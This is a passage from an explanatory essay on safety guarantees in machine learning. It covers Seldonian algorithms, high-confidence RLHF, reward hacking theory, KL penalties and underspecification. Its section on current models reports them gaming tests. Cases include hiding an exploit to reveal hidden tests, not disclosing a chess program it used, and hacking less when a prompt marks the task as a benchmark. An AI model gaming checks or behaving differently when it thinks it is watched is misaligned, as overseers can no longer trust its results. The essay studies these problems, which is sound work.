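Linear regression, a small neural network and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) all underrated women relative to men, by 0.27 or 0.28 of a grade point. Three versions of the quasi-Seldonian algorithm had gaps of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.01, in women's favour, and slightly higher squared errors. A fixed penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 left a gap of 0.26. With a coefficient of 1, the gap was 0.04, which is within the tolerance, but Thomas and colleagues judged from the error bars that the gap would exceed the tolerance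 too often.

The result shows that the test is practical at this scale, but it provides little evidence about whether the failure rate is below 5%. To get a prediction for every student, the researchers trained each algorithm 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time. Any two of these training sets share all but two students, so the runs provide little more evidence than a single trial would.

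Their classification experiment is better evidence on that point. The task was to predict whether a student's average would reach 3.0, and they repeated it 250 times at each of many sample sizes, with a new sample each time. The experiment covered five definitions of unfairness from the research literature. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the research, describes how a user of this algorithm types in a definition. For example, |FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1 limits to 0.1 the difference between the shares of successful men and successful women whom the classifier wrongly predicts will fail.

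| Definition | What the classifier must keep similar for men and women | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Share predicted to succeed, as a ratio | At least 80% |
| Demographic parity | Share predicted to succeed, as a difference | 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | False negative rate | 0.20 |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate | 0.20 |
| Equalised odds | Both error rates | 0.35 |

The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials for every definition and sample size. Two existing methods for fair classification, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each broke it far more often under at least one definition.

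Part of that comparison is unfair to the existing methods. The Fairlearn code could enforce only demographic parity and equalised odds, so Thomas and colleagues had it enforce equalised odds when testing the other three definitions. Fairness Constraints was designed only for disparate impact. The stronger evidence is that, when the training set was small, both methods often returned classifiers that were unfair even under the definitions they were designed to enforce. In the same conditions the Seldonian algorithms often returned no classifier, which counts as a success when the failure rate is calculated. With enough data, they returned classifiers about as accurate as the best of the others.

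### Adjusting insulin doses

The third experiment concerned type 1 diabetes, in which a person injects insulin before each meal. Too little leaves blood sugar high, and too much can push it dangerously low. The dose follows a formula with two personal settings, CR and CF:

dose = (blood sugar − target)/CF + carbohydrates/CR.

Suppose a person's blood sugar is 50 units above the target and the meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate. With CR = 10 and CF = 12.5, the dose is 4 + 6 = 10 units of insulin. With CR = 8.5 and CF = 10, it is about 12.1 units. For the simulated patient in the main experiment, the first pair of settings was close to ideal and the second often caused dangerously low blood sugar.

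The data came from days on which the patient used settings drawn at random from a range that a doctor might propose. The algorithm could keep this range or narrow it to one of 27 smaller regions, each a quarter of its size. To estimate how well a region would work, it averaged the results from past days whose settings fell inside that region and corrected the average using an approximate model of the patient. The objective penalised low blood sugar twice as heavily as high blood sugar. A separate safety requirement was that, with 95% probability, the new region would not increase a measure of low blood sugar.

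With only 27 candidate regions, the algorithm did not have to split the data. It computed a bound for each region and one for the original range, and divided the 5% error rate among the 28 bounds. All 28 then hold at once with a probability of about 95%, so the algorithm could pick the best region that passed.

Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials comparing their method with a version that had no safety requirement and always chose the region with the highest estimated score. That version often made low blood sugar more common, although its objective penalised low blood sugar. In some trials, the region it chose scored worse on the objective than the original range. Low blood sugar varies a lot from day to day, so the estimated scores are noisy averages, and the highest of 27 is likely to be an overestimate. A larger penalty would not fix this, because the error is in the estimate.

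The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never made low blood sugar more common. It sometimes found an improvement within a month and always did within about five months. Requiring safety added little delay here, because the standard version became 95% safe at around 75 days, roughly when the quasi-Seldonian one began to return solutions regularly. The benefit was that the quasi-Seldonian version avoided unsafe changes during those 75 days and let users know when that period was over. This was a simulation with a simple dosing rule, and Thomas and colleagues warn against using either algorithm on patients in its current form.

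Time spent with high blood sugar often rose, because the requirement did not limit it. When the researchers forbade an increase in high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in all 32 trials. They checked the 27 regions, and each one either broke the new rule or lowered the objective.

### High-confidence training for language models

Chittepu and colleagues applied the same procedure to language models. Their method, high-confidence RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF by setting a stricter limit on the average cost during training and adding a test at the end.

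During training, a Lagrange multiplier enforces the requirement that the average cost plus a safety margin stay below a threshold τ. The safety margin is four times the t-test's margin for the current batch of responses plus twice its margin for the held-out set. After training, the model answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound is too high, the user gets no new model and can go back to the old one.

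They prove that this procedure returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ, assuming that the average cost is normally distributed and that future prompts resemble the held-out ones. As printed, the algorithm compares the bound with zero instead of with τ, so the proof covers only τ = 0. A user with a stricter threshold would have to subtract it from the bound before making the comparison.

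The main experiment trained Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with δ = 0.1. None of the 30 models was unsafe on a large separate dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, there would be only a 4% chance of seeing no failures, so this is reasonable evidence that the rate is lower. But the safety test rejected none of the 30 candidates, so the good result came entirely from the cautious training.

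With a larger model, Llama 3.2-3B, they tried five thresholds from 0 down to −12, training on 72,000 prompts and testing on 4,000. The new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single run.

They also used GPT-4 to compare the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It rated the new method's answer more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30. For harmlessness, it rated the new method's answer better on 46 and worse on 29. The difference in helpfulness is hard to attribute to chance, but the difference in harmlessness is borderline.

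### Limiting the average harm instead

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that releases a blend of two policies, an old one that the user knows to be acceptably safe and a new one that may be better but is untested. This method gives a different guarantee and avoids the choice between releasing a model and withholding it.

The blend limits how much more likely the new policy can make any action. For each action, it takes the smaller of the new policy's probability and β times the old policy's, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the old policy takes a cautious action 90% of the time and a bold one 10% of the time, and the new policy takes them 20% and 80% of the time. With β = 1, the smaller values are 20% and 10%, so the blend is cautious two-thirds of the time and bold one-third. With β = 2, the smaller values are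 both 20%, so the blend is split evenly. If the bold action breaks a rule 30% of the time and the cautious one never does, the old policy breaks the rule 3% of the time, the blend breaks it 10% of the time with β = 1 and 15% with β = 2, and the new policy breaks it 24% of the time.

In practice nobody knows the 30%, so the method estimates each blend's risk from the old policy's records. It gives more weight to actions that the blend would take more often, and adds an allowance for the worst possible next case. It starts with a very small β, which reproduces the old policy, and raises β until the estimated risk would exceed the user's limit, α.

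The guarantee is that the expected loss is at most α plus a term that depends on how much β could change if one record were different. The expectation is over both the choice of records and the cases the policy is applied to. This guarantee doesn't imply a Seldonian guarantee, or follow from one. Suppose a user will accept harm in 5% of cases. A procedure that produced a harmless policy from half of all datasets and a policy with a 10% harm rate from the other half would meet the limit on average, but as a Seldonian algorithm it would fail half the time. Conversely, a Seldonian algorithm with δ = 5% could return a policy with a 5% harm rate from 95% of datasets and a policy that always causes harm from the rest, which would make the average harm rate 9.75%.

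A hospital choosing one policy for all its patients has reason to prefer the Seldonian guarantee, because it makes the choice only once. A guarantee that holds on average suits a user who makes many small decisions and can tolerate a few bad ones. Prinster and colleagues similarly say that their guarantee is less informative about individual decisions than about a whole population.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, over 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The method held the infeasible share near the chosen limit, and limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better final designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A limit that loose makes sense when infeasible proposals only waste attempts, but it would be useless if they could harm people.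 The exact weights take too much computation, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem does not cover.

### The user has to define the behaviour

These guarantees apply only to what g measures. Thomas and colleagues try to make g easy to define, and the insulin algorithm is their best example. A doctor can look at a day's blood-sugar record and mark it acceptable or not, without knowing which settings cause bad days. UMass Amherst suggests that future users might define unwanted behaviour in a conversation or by demonstrating what they want.

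This makes it easier to express a concern that the user already has, but Thomas and colleagues state that they do not address behaviour the user never considered. The rise in high blood sugar shows that a user can leave out even a well-known behaviour. A user who adds more requirements to avoid such surprises will need more data, because each requirement must pass its own test, and may find that no model can meet them all.

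In the hiring example, an employer might ask for both average predictions and average errors to be similar across the two groups. A line of slope s gives average predictions that differ by 2s and average errors that differ by 2 − 2s, so no slope makes both differences small. A Seldonian algorithm should then return "No Solution Found" with high probability, which is the right answer. But it also returns this when there are too few records, and Thomas and colleagues leave open how an algorithm could explain which reason applies.

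For language models, the difficulty is the cost model. The held-out costs in high-confidence RLHF are another network's estimates, unlike the students' held-out grades, which were real. If the costs have a standard deviation of 5, the t-test's margin for 4,000 prompts with δ = 0.1 is only about 0.1. Errors in the cost model can be far larger, and the test cannot detect them because it uses the same model to measure harm.

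Even the zero point of the cost is arbitrary. Chittepu and colleagues dropped Safe RLHF's safety labels and trained only on comparisons, which depend on the difference between two costs. Costs of 3 and 1 fit a comparison as well as costs of 1 and −1, but both responses are over the limit of zero in the first case and only one is in the second. An average cost below zero therefore doesn't establish that most of the responses are harmless. Developers could avoid the problem by asking people to judge the held-out responses. If people judged 4,000 responses and found none harmful, the developers could be 95% confident that people would call fewer than about one in 1,300 responses harmful.

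### Trying again, and going without

A developer whose model fails the test will usually change something and try again. If each unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 14 independent attempts passes is 51%. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that running a Seldonian algorithm k times raises the permitted failure probability from δ to as much as kδ.

Developers can allow for multiple attempts if they plan ahead. For ten attempts in the example with a tolerance of 0.1, they would give each attempt an error rate of 0.5%, which raises the minimum from about 770 people per group to about 1,580. They can reuse the same held-out people if they learn only whether each model passed and stop at the first success. If they also see the measured gap, they can tune the next model to those people, and the calculation no longer holds. The guarantee therefore depends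 on an accurate record of attempts, and an outsider who sees one passing result can't tell how many failures came before it.

Withholding a model can also cause harm that the framework does not count, because it defines "No Solution Found" as acceptable whatever happens next. If the employer goes back to an old line with a gap of 0.67, applicants in group A are worse off than they would have been with a new line whose gap was probably 0.05 but which the employer could not confirm from the data. Thomas and colleagues recommend returning "No Solution Found" mainly when an existing system can stay in use, and accept that their approach may not suit problems that require a new decision. In the insulin experiment, they defined g relative to the existing treatment, so keeping that treatment could not increase the harm.

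### Direct control or a filter

Thomas and colleagues say that their framework gives users the direct control that changing Θ or f does not. A sceptic could answer that the algorithm is ordinary constrained training with a filter at the end. The proof of safety supports this reading, because it relies only on the final test and would hold even if the candidate came from a penalty, a multiplier or a random guess. The test limits which models people can use without changing how any model behaves.

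δ limits how often the whole procedure returns a bad model, not the share of bad models among those it returns. Suppose 1,000 companies each train one model, and training is so poor that 980 of the candidates are unacceptable. If each of these passes 5% of the time, the most the guarantee allows, 49 get through. If the 20 good candidates each pass 90% of the time, 18 get through. The procedure fails in 4.9% of runs, which is within the guarantee, but 49 of the 67 released models are unacceptable. Models far over the limit would pass much less often, but users still depend on good training.

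The best reply is that the user cares about the output of the whole procedure, which is what the requirement covers. An employer can state a tolerance of 0.1 and an error rate of 5% without knowing λ, the distribution of applicants or the behaviour of any particular line. No setting of a fixed penalty gives the same assurance. The test also influences training, since the algorithm searches for candidates that are predicted to pass, and in the 30 runs of high-confidence RLHF this made the filter unnecessary. Data-driven robust optimisation meets the definition without a filter, by removing doubtful solutions from Θ before training.

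The user directly controls the risk of receiving an unacceptable model, which is an improvement over a penalty whose effect nobody can predict. But getting an acceptable model still depends on training, which the user influences by the same means as before. An employer who receives "No Solution Found" has to collect more data, loosen the tolerance, or choose a different feasible set Θ or objective function f.

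## Whether an imperfect objective can be safe to optimise

Penalties, constraints and safety tests all need a score that a computer can calculate, and that score is usually a proxy for what people want. In one racing game, an AI-controlled boat learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track, because power-ups earned points. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a proxy in a way that lowers the true objective it stands for. A designer who cannot write down the true objective would like a proxy that is safe to optimise, meaning that raising it can never make the true result worse.

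*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines when a proxy reward is hackable relative to a true reward and a set of policies. The two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies A and B such that A has the higher expected return on the proxy and B has the higher expected true return. Training that moved from B to A would then raise the proxy return and lower the true return. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. The definition permits ties, so an unhackable proxy can rank two policies equally when their true returns differ, but it cannot reverse their order.

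### Three rooms to clean

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a list of the rooms the robot cleans, and its return is the sum of the points for those rooms. The table gives the points for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | A reversed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | No | None |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | Yes | Attic alone (proxy 1, true 1) against bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true 2) |
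| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | No | None |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | Yes | Attic and bedroom (proxy 2, true 2.5) against kitchen alone (proxy 1, true 3) |

Here the proxy can leave out one room without harm, but not two. When every room is actually worth one point and the proxy has no negative weights, the pair is unhackable exactly when the largest weight is no more than the sum of the other two. If a designer drew the three weights at random between 0 and 1, half of the proxies would be hackable.

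The designer has less margin for error when there are more rooms. If ten rooms each had a true value of 1 and the designer overvalued five of them by 30%, the proxy would be hackable, because cleaning four of the overvalued rooms would score 5.2 while cleaning the five others would score 5.

### Policies that involve chance

The first row of the table holds only if the robot must either clean a room or leave it alone. Suppose it can also toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. That policy scores 0.5 on average on both the proxy [1, 1, 0] and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The coin-tossing policy is better on the proxy and worse on the true reward, so the pair is now hackable.

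Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment with finitely many states and actions, two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies under consideration in the same order, unless one of the rewards is trivial and gives every policy the same return. The theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which means that the set includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are only slightly different.

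The proof relies on expected return being a weighted sum. A policy's visit count for a state and action is how often, on average, it takes that action in that state, with later visits counted for less. Expected return is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so it is linear in the visit counts. Similarly, the robot's return is linear in its probabilities of cleaning each room.

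Inside an open set, a small policy change can move the visit counts in any direction the environment allows. Each reward has one direction in which its return rises fastest. If these directions differ for two rewards, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. For example, if the robot cleans each room half the time, switching to cleaning the attic 60% of the time and the kitchen 30% adds 0.1 to the proxy return and subtracts 0.1 from the true return. If the directions are the same, the two rewards rank all policies the same way, because both returns are linear in the visit counts.

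Looking only at good policies does not help. A robot that always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen gets the best possible score on the proxy [1, 1, 0], which is 2, and its true return is also 2. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the other two rooms 95% of the time scores 1.9 on the proxy, but its true return is 2.9.

Strictly, the theorem does not cover a large neural network. The network has far fewer weights than there are situations it could encounter, so the policies it can represent contain no open subset of the space of all policies. But the argument about directions still applies. If the proxy and the true return rise fastest in different directions at some setting of the weights, then some adjustment from that setting will raise the proxy and lower the true return. Two different rewards would rise fastest in the same direction at every setting only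 by an unlikely coincidence.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward describing only a narrow task is a proxy for everything its designers value, and that it will be hackable with respect to those values when policies can randomise.

### Finite sets of policies

If the set of policies is finite, however, the second theorem in the same paper shows that every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually alters the true reward until it reverses the order of two policies. Just before the first reversal, the two policies must tie, and the altered reward at that point is the proxy.

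If we start the robot's proxy at [1, 1, 1] and slowly lower the points for the kitchen, nothing goes wrong until they drop below zero. Cleaning the kitchen as well as the other rooms then lowers the proxy's value. At exactly zero, which is [1, 1, 0], cleaning the kitchen doesn't change the proxy's value.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The condition is needed because, with only two policies, any non-trivial reward ranks one above the other, so two such rewards either agree completely or rank the policies in opposite orders. The correction excludes only such degenerate cases and does not change the rest of the theory.

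The same paper extends the theory to a designer who has the right reward but the wrong world model. Such a model is exploitable if one policy has a higher expected return than another under the model but a lower one in reality. The earlier proof does not apply, because expected return is not linear in a world model's probabilities. The new proof compares the directions of policy change in which the modelled and real returns rise fastest. It shows that if the set of policies contains an open set, any non-trivial world model is exploitable unless it orders the policies exactly as their real returns do. Unlike in the earlier result, restricting the designer to a finite set of policies does not always avoid the problem.

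The paper does offer a weaker guarantee over short horizons. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the world model misplaces at most a share δ of the probability of what happens next. Consider only disagreements in which the model favours one policy by more than ε and reality favours the other by more than ε. None can occur if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

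With ε = 1 and δ = 1%, H is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends H to only 101 steps. This matters more for planners that maximise return inside a learned world model than for the verifiers in guaranteed safe AI, which check whether a limit holds and do not need the model to rank policies.

### Combining a restricted set with an imperfect objective

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must prevent hacking by limiting the set of policies, limiting optimisation, or giving up on rewards. Limiting the set works best when the restriction covers what the proxy leaves out. If a hard rule makes the robot always clean the kitchen, the proxy [1, 1, 0] orders the remaining policies exactly as the true reward does, even when the robot can choose at random whether to clean each of the other two rooms.

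The designer has to know that the kitchen is missing from the proxy, though. A rule about something else excludes some policies but doesn't fix the proxy. Capping insulin at 10 units prevents the worst overdoses, but a reward that penalises low blood sugar too little can still favour the wrong dose between 0 and 10. A safe proxy always exists when the set of policies is finite, but finding one requires knowing the true reward. Thomas and colleagues based their argument on the designer lacking that knowledge.

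A measure used as an objective has to rank policies correctly, whereas one used as a constraint, g, only has to exclude the unacceptable ones. If g overstates harm everywhere, it is inaccurate but safe, although it excludes some good policies. No objective can be made safe by erring in one direction, because training follows it in every comparison. This is a good reason to put what must not happen into a constraint and use the objective to choose among the rest, provided that g errs only by overstating harm. The cost model that Pandit and colleagues examined was overly cautious on the responses they checked, but nobody can assume that a trained network is cautious everywhere.

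### Whether the definition is too strict

Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, two rewards are hackable if they rank a single pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the loss in true reward is tiny and training would never reach either policy. They call this definition "arguably too strict". It also counts harmless reversals. For example, a robot that learns to wash dishes might in principle have solved climate change instead, earning no proxy reward and enormous true reward, but training is unlikely to find that policy and then abandon it.

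The robot example supports this reply. When coin tosses are allowed, [1, 1, 0] is hackable, yet every policy that maximises it cleans the attic and the bedroom, so the true return is at least 2 out of 3. The theorem shows that training could lower the true return at some point, but it doesn't limit how large the drop is or how likely it is.

Other results show how large the loss can be. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimising a proxy which omits some of what matters can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. The proof assumes that each further increase in one feature adds less benefit and requires a larger reduction in the others. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies for nine settings and saw hacking in five. In some cases the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, then the true reward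 suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so a developer who checked only early in training would have trusted the proxy.

So the reply shows that the theorem should not be read as a forecast. It does not show that a given proxy is safe, because that depends on which policies training reaches, and nobody can yet predict this for a large network. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice, but measurements from 2026 have made that remark out of date.

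### Staying close to a reference model

If training is safe only while the policy stays close to familiar ones, the natural safeguard is to keep it close. The KL penalty described at the start does this by lowering the objective as a language model moves away from a reference model.

In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues studied the effect of distance from the reference model. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and optimised against the smaller ones. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports that they fitted true quality as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. When the system picked the best of n responses, the gain in true quality followed a curve of the form d(a − bd), with a and b fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, while the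 proxy score keeps rising. A developer who knew a and b could stop at the peak, but estimating them requires measuring true quality.

In 2024, Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can fail altogether when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the reference model's responses have an error above t with probability 1/t², for every t from 1 upwards. One response in a trillion then has an error above a million. A policy that produces those responses one time in a thousand raises the average proxy score by about 2,000. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.02, and its responses need be no better than before. With light tails, such as errors that exceed t with probability e⁻ᵗ, the same shift in probability would raise the average score by only 0.03. Kwa and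 colleagues found that the reward models they tested appeared light-tailed, and a reward that only records pass or fail cannot have heavy tails.

Even then, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an analysis of training with automatic checkers, points out that the penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Hacking stays rare if the reference model rarely hacks and the divergence is small. If the reference model hacks once in a million responses, a divergence of 0.1 allows the policy to hack in up to about 1.2% of responses, a divergence of 1 in up to about 9.5%, and a divergence of 10 in up to about 76%.

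The coefficient β matters just as much. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. For responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt,

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β].

Suppose a hack scores one point more than an honest answer, and the reference model again produces it once in a million responses. With β = 0.1, the trained model hacks about 2% of the time. With β = 0.05, it hacks 99.8% of the time. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, the proxy score alone determines which one the trained model favours.

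Other measures of distance are more sensitive to rare responses. According to *Goodhart in the Planner*, Huang and colleagues showed that a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which averages squared probability ratios, gives guarantees that KL cannot. For the heavy-tailed policy above, the χ² divergence is about a million. A quantilizer, one of the alternatives that Skalse and colleagues list, limits the ratio directly. If it picks at random from the top-scoring 1% of the reference model's responses, no response can become more than 100 times as likely, so a one-in-a-million hack has a probability of at most one in ten thousand. The drawback is that good but unusual responses stay rare too.

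The route training takes to the optimum also seems to matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model with the current one. Each reset multiplies the optimal policy by another factor of exp(r/β), so k stages should end at the same policy as one stage with the smaller coefficient β/k. The proxy scores roughly matched this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The paper attributes this to the route training takes, including its tendency to settle where small changes in the weights have little effect. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* warns that an idealised penalty for steep gradients can drop to zero while the policy still gives some wrong answers.

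Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL term, so whatever protection it offers is often missing when optimisation is heaviest.

### Repairing the reward

Staying close to a reference policy also works poorly when that policy is bad. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that keeps the designer's proxy reward and adds a learned correction to it. The method trains a policy on the current reward, asks people whether that policy or a reference policy behaves better, adjusts the correction, and repeats. It is designed to leave the reward unchanged where the proxy already ranked the two behaviours correctly. Where the proxy ranked them wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one.

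They tested the method in four simulations whose rewards had known faults. In one, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed learned to block a motorway slip road so that nobody could merge in front of them. In another, a reward that emphasised the cost of treatment led to insulin doses that sacrificed the patient's health. The method matched or beat every alternative in all four simulations, including one that optimised the original proxy while staying close to the reference policy. It still did so when the reference policy was random.

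Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated the preferences from the true reward, with some noise, so the preferences contained no systematic errors. Each result is an average of three runs. The repaired reward is still a proxy, and when they optimised it for longer, the insulin policy eventually got worse, although the traffic and pandemic policies did not.

The guarantee for the repaired reward is modest. Under strong assumptions, including noiseless preferences, the trained policy is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing. The repaired reward and the true reward are then unhackable over a set of just those two policies.

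### Reward hacking in current models

Evaluators of language models mostly measure how often a finished model exploits a test, which is slightly different from what the theorems cover. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses forbidden strategies. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected the highest cheating rate it had found in any public model on its standard setup. In one task, the model hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

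METR tried to measure the length of software task, in human working hours, that Sol completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement, so the hacking had made the proxy nearly useless for its purpose.

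Rates of reward hacking differ widely between tests. Claude Opus 4.5 never hacked in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), where the worst model hacked in 13.9% of runs. In *SpecBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 hacked in 84% of runs on tasks that reward faster code. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that would take a person eight hours or more.

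In *SpecBench*, the gap between the proxy score and the real one widened as agents got more steps, so the pattern of overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues saw in training also appears within a single task.

Newer models often engage in less reward hacking. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, gives a hacking rate of 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview on coding problems with no honest solution, compared with 45% for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, though those flags cover more than reward hacking. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

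In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) reviews the year's evidence on whether more capable models hack their rewards less and finds it mixed. More capable models hack more on some benchmarks but less on *SpecBench*. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning gets harder as models advance, and that it is fixing or removing training environments that encourage misbehaviour.

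Asking models to use legitimate methods has helped little in several of these tests. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt that stressed valid methods cut hacking by six percentage points. Rogero reproduces a 2025 experiment by METR in which a model hacked in 80% of runs, and in 95% when the prompt asked it to use methods the task's designer likely intended.

Clearer wording can matter much more when the task is ambiguous. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated a test in which Astra was asked to show its own ability at chess, and Astra used a chess program in all 20 runs. When the instructions defined "your own ability" as its own reasoning, it used the program in none of five runs. Some of the behaviour measured as hacking may therefore be misunderstanding, although Astra never disclosed the chess program in its final answers.

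A low measured rate of hacking can also be misleading. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs on one task, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line identifying the task as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for its predecessor (57% and 53%). These experiments were quick and tentative, but they suggest that a test can understate how often a model hacks elsewhere if the model can tell it is being tested. METR adds that if future models are caught misbehaving less often, the reason could be that they conceal it better.

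### What would settle the matter

Developers could test the strictness reply. If training visits only harmless policies, true quality should keep rising until the end of an ordinary run. To check this, developers would need a measure of true quality that training doesn't use, such as expert review or hidden tests, and would need to apply it at many points in the run and over many tasks. If true quality peaked before the end, that would show that hacking lowers it in practice, and developers would know when to stop training. For reward models, developers could also publish how large the rarest errors are, since the effectiveness of a KL penalty depends on their size.

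Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals smaller than some ε and weighting the others by how likely they are to occur during training. A theorem of that kind would need an account of which policies arise during training, and no such account exists for large networks. The theorem also would not show which goals a model learns when its reward is correct.

For finished models, the most useful evidence would come from randomly chosen runs on real tasks that the model has no reason to mistake for tests. Reviewers would need to read these runs closely enough to recognise any hack.

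## Whether models with equal scores behave alike

Even if f scores every training case exactly as people would want, training can go wrong, because "arg max" refers to a set. If two models tie for the highest f, the algorithm may return either. This does no harm if they behave alike wherever people use them. But f is an average over a collection of cases, and two models with the same average can behave very differently in cases outside that collection.

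### Same data, different seed

Suppose a hospital measures every patient's blood sugar on two machines, which have always agreed. A model estimates the true level from the two readings, x₁ and x₂, as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Since x₁ = x₂ in every record, any weights that add up to 1 give a perfect score on both training and held-out records. As in the earlier example with two weights, gradient descent moves both by equal amounts, so their difference keeps its random starting value. If each weight starts as a random draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the final w₂ has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.7.

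Suppose the second machine starts reading 10 units too high. Each model's estimate is then wrong by 10w₂. Across training runs, the error averages 5 units, with a standard deviation of 7. About a quarter of the runs give estimates that are too low, because they ended with a negative w₂. The hospital could not have distinguished these models by testing them on its old records.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with similar held-out performance. The paper separates this from a more familiar problem, in which the most accurate model has to use a misleading clue in the data. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink recorded a doctor's judgement,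 which may have drawn on information missing from the image, so a classifier that ignored the ink would have scored worse. Every training run on such data should produce a model with the same fault. With underspecification, a model without the fault scores just as well, but the training procedure cannot distinguish it from the faulty ones.

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model repeatedly, changing only details such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. They checked that the models did equally well on ordinary held-out data, then gave them stress tests. Some tests compared performance across groups of people or kinds of case. Others used altered data, such as noisy images, or changed one detail of an input to see whether the output changed when it shouldn't.

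The models' results spread apart, whereas a problem with the data should make them all do worse by about the same amount. D'Amour and colleagues found this spread in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. A developer who picks a seed or a step size for convenience may therefore be affecting how the model treats some group of patients, with no sign of it in the test score.

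They also conclude, more hopefully, that requiring acceptable behaviour need not reduce accuracy when an acceptable model is among those that tie. In the hiring example, by contrast, a smaller gap always meant a larger squared error. The hospital could require w₂ = 0 without losing accuracy, but only if it suspected the second machine, so it lacks the same kind of knowledge that Thomas and colleagues' employer lacks.

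Language models can be sensitive to the seed too. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small chat model 60 times, asking it to score each of its answers from 0 to 9 and using that score as the reward. Each run used one of two wordings to ask for the score, and every run began from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Some of the trained models claimed to have feelings, one became a Party loyalist, and another padded its answers with praise for its own work. Zhong describes this as a toy project, and since each model set its own scores, the models did not have equal scores on a shared objective. The runs illustrate what seeds can do when the objective barely constrains the outcome.

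### The coin at the end of the level

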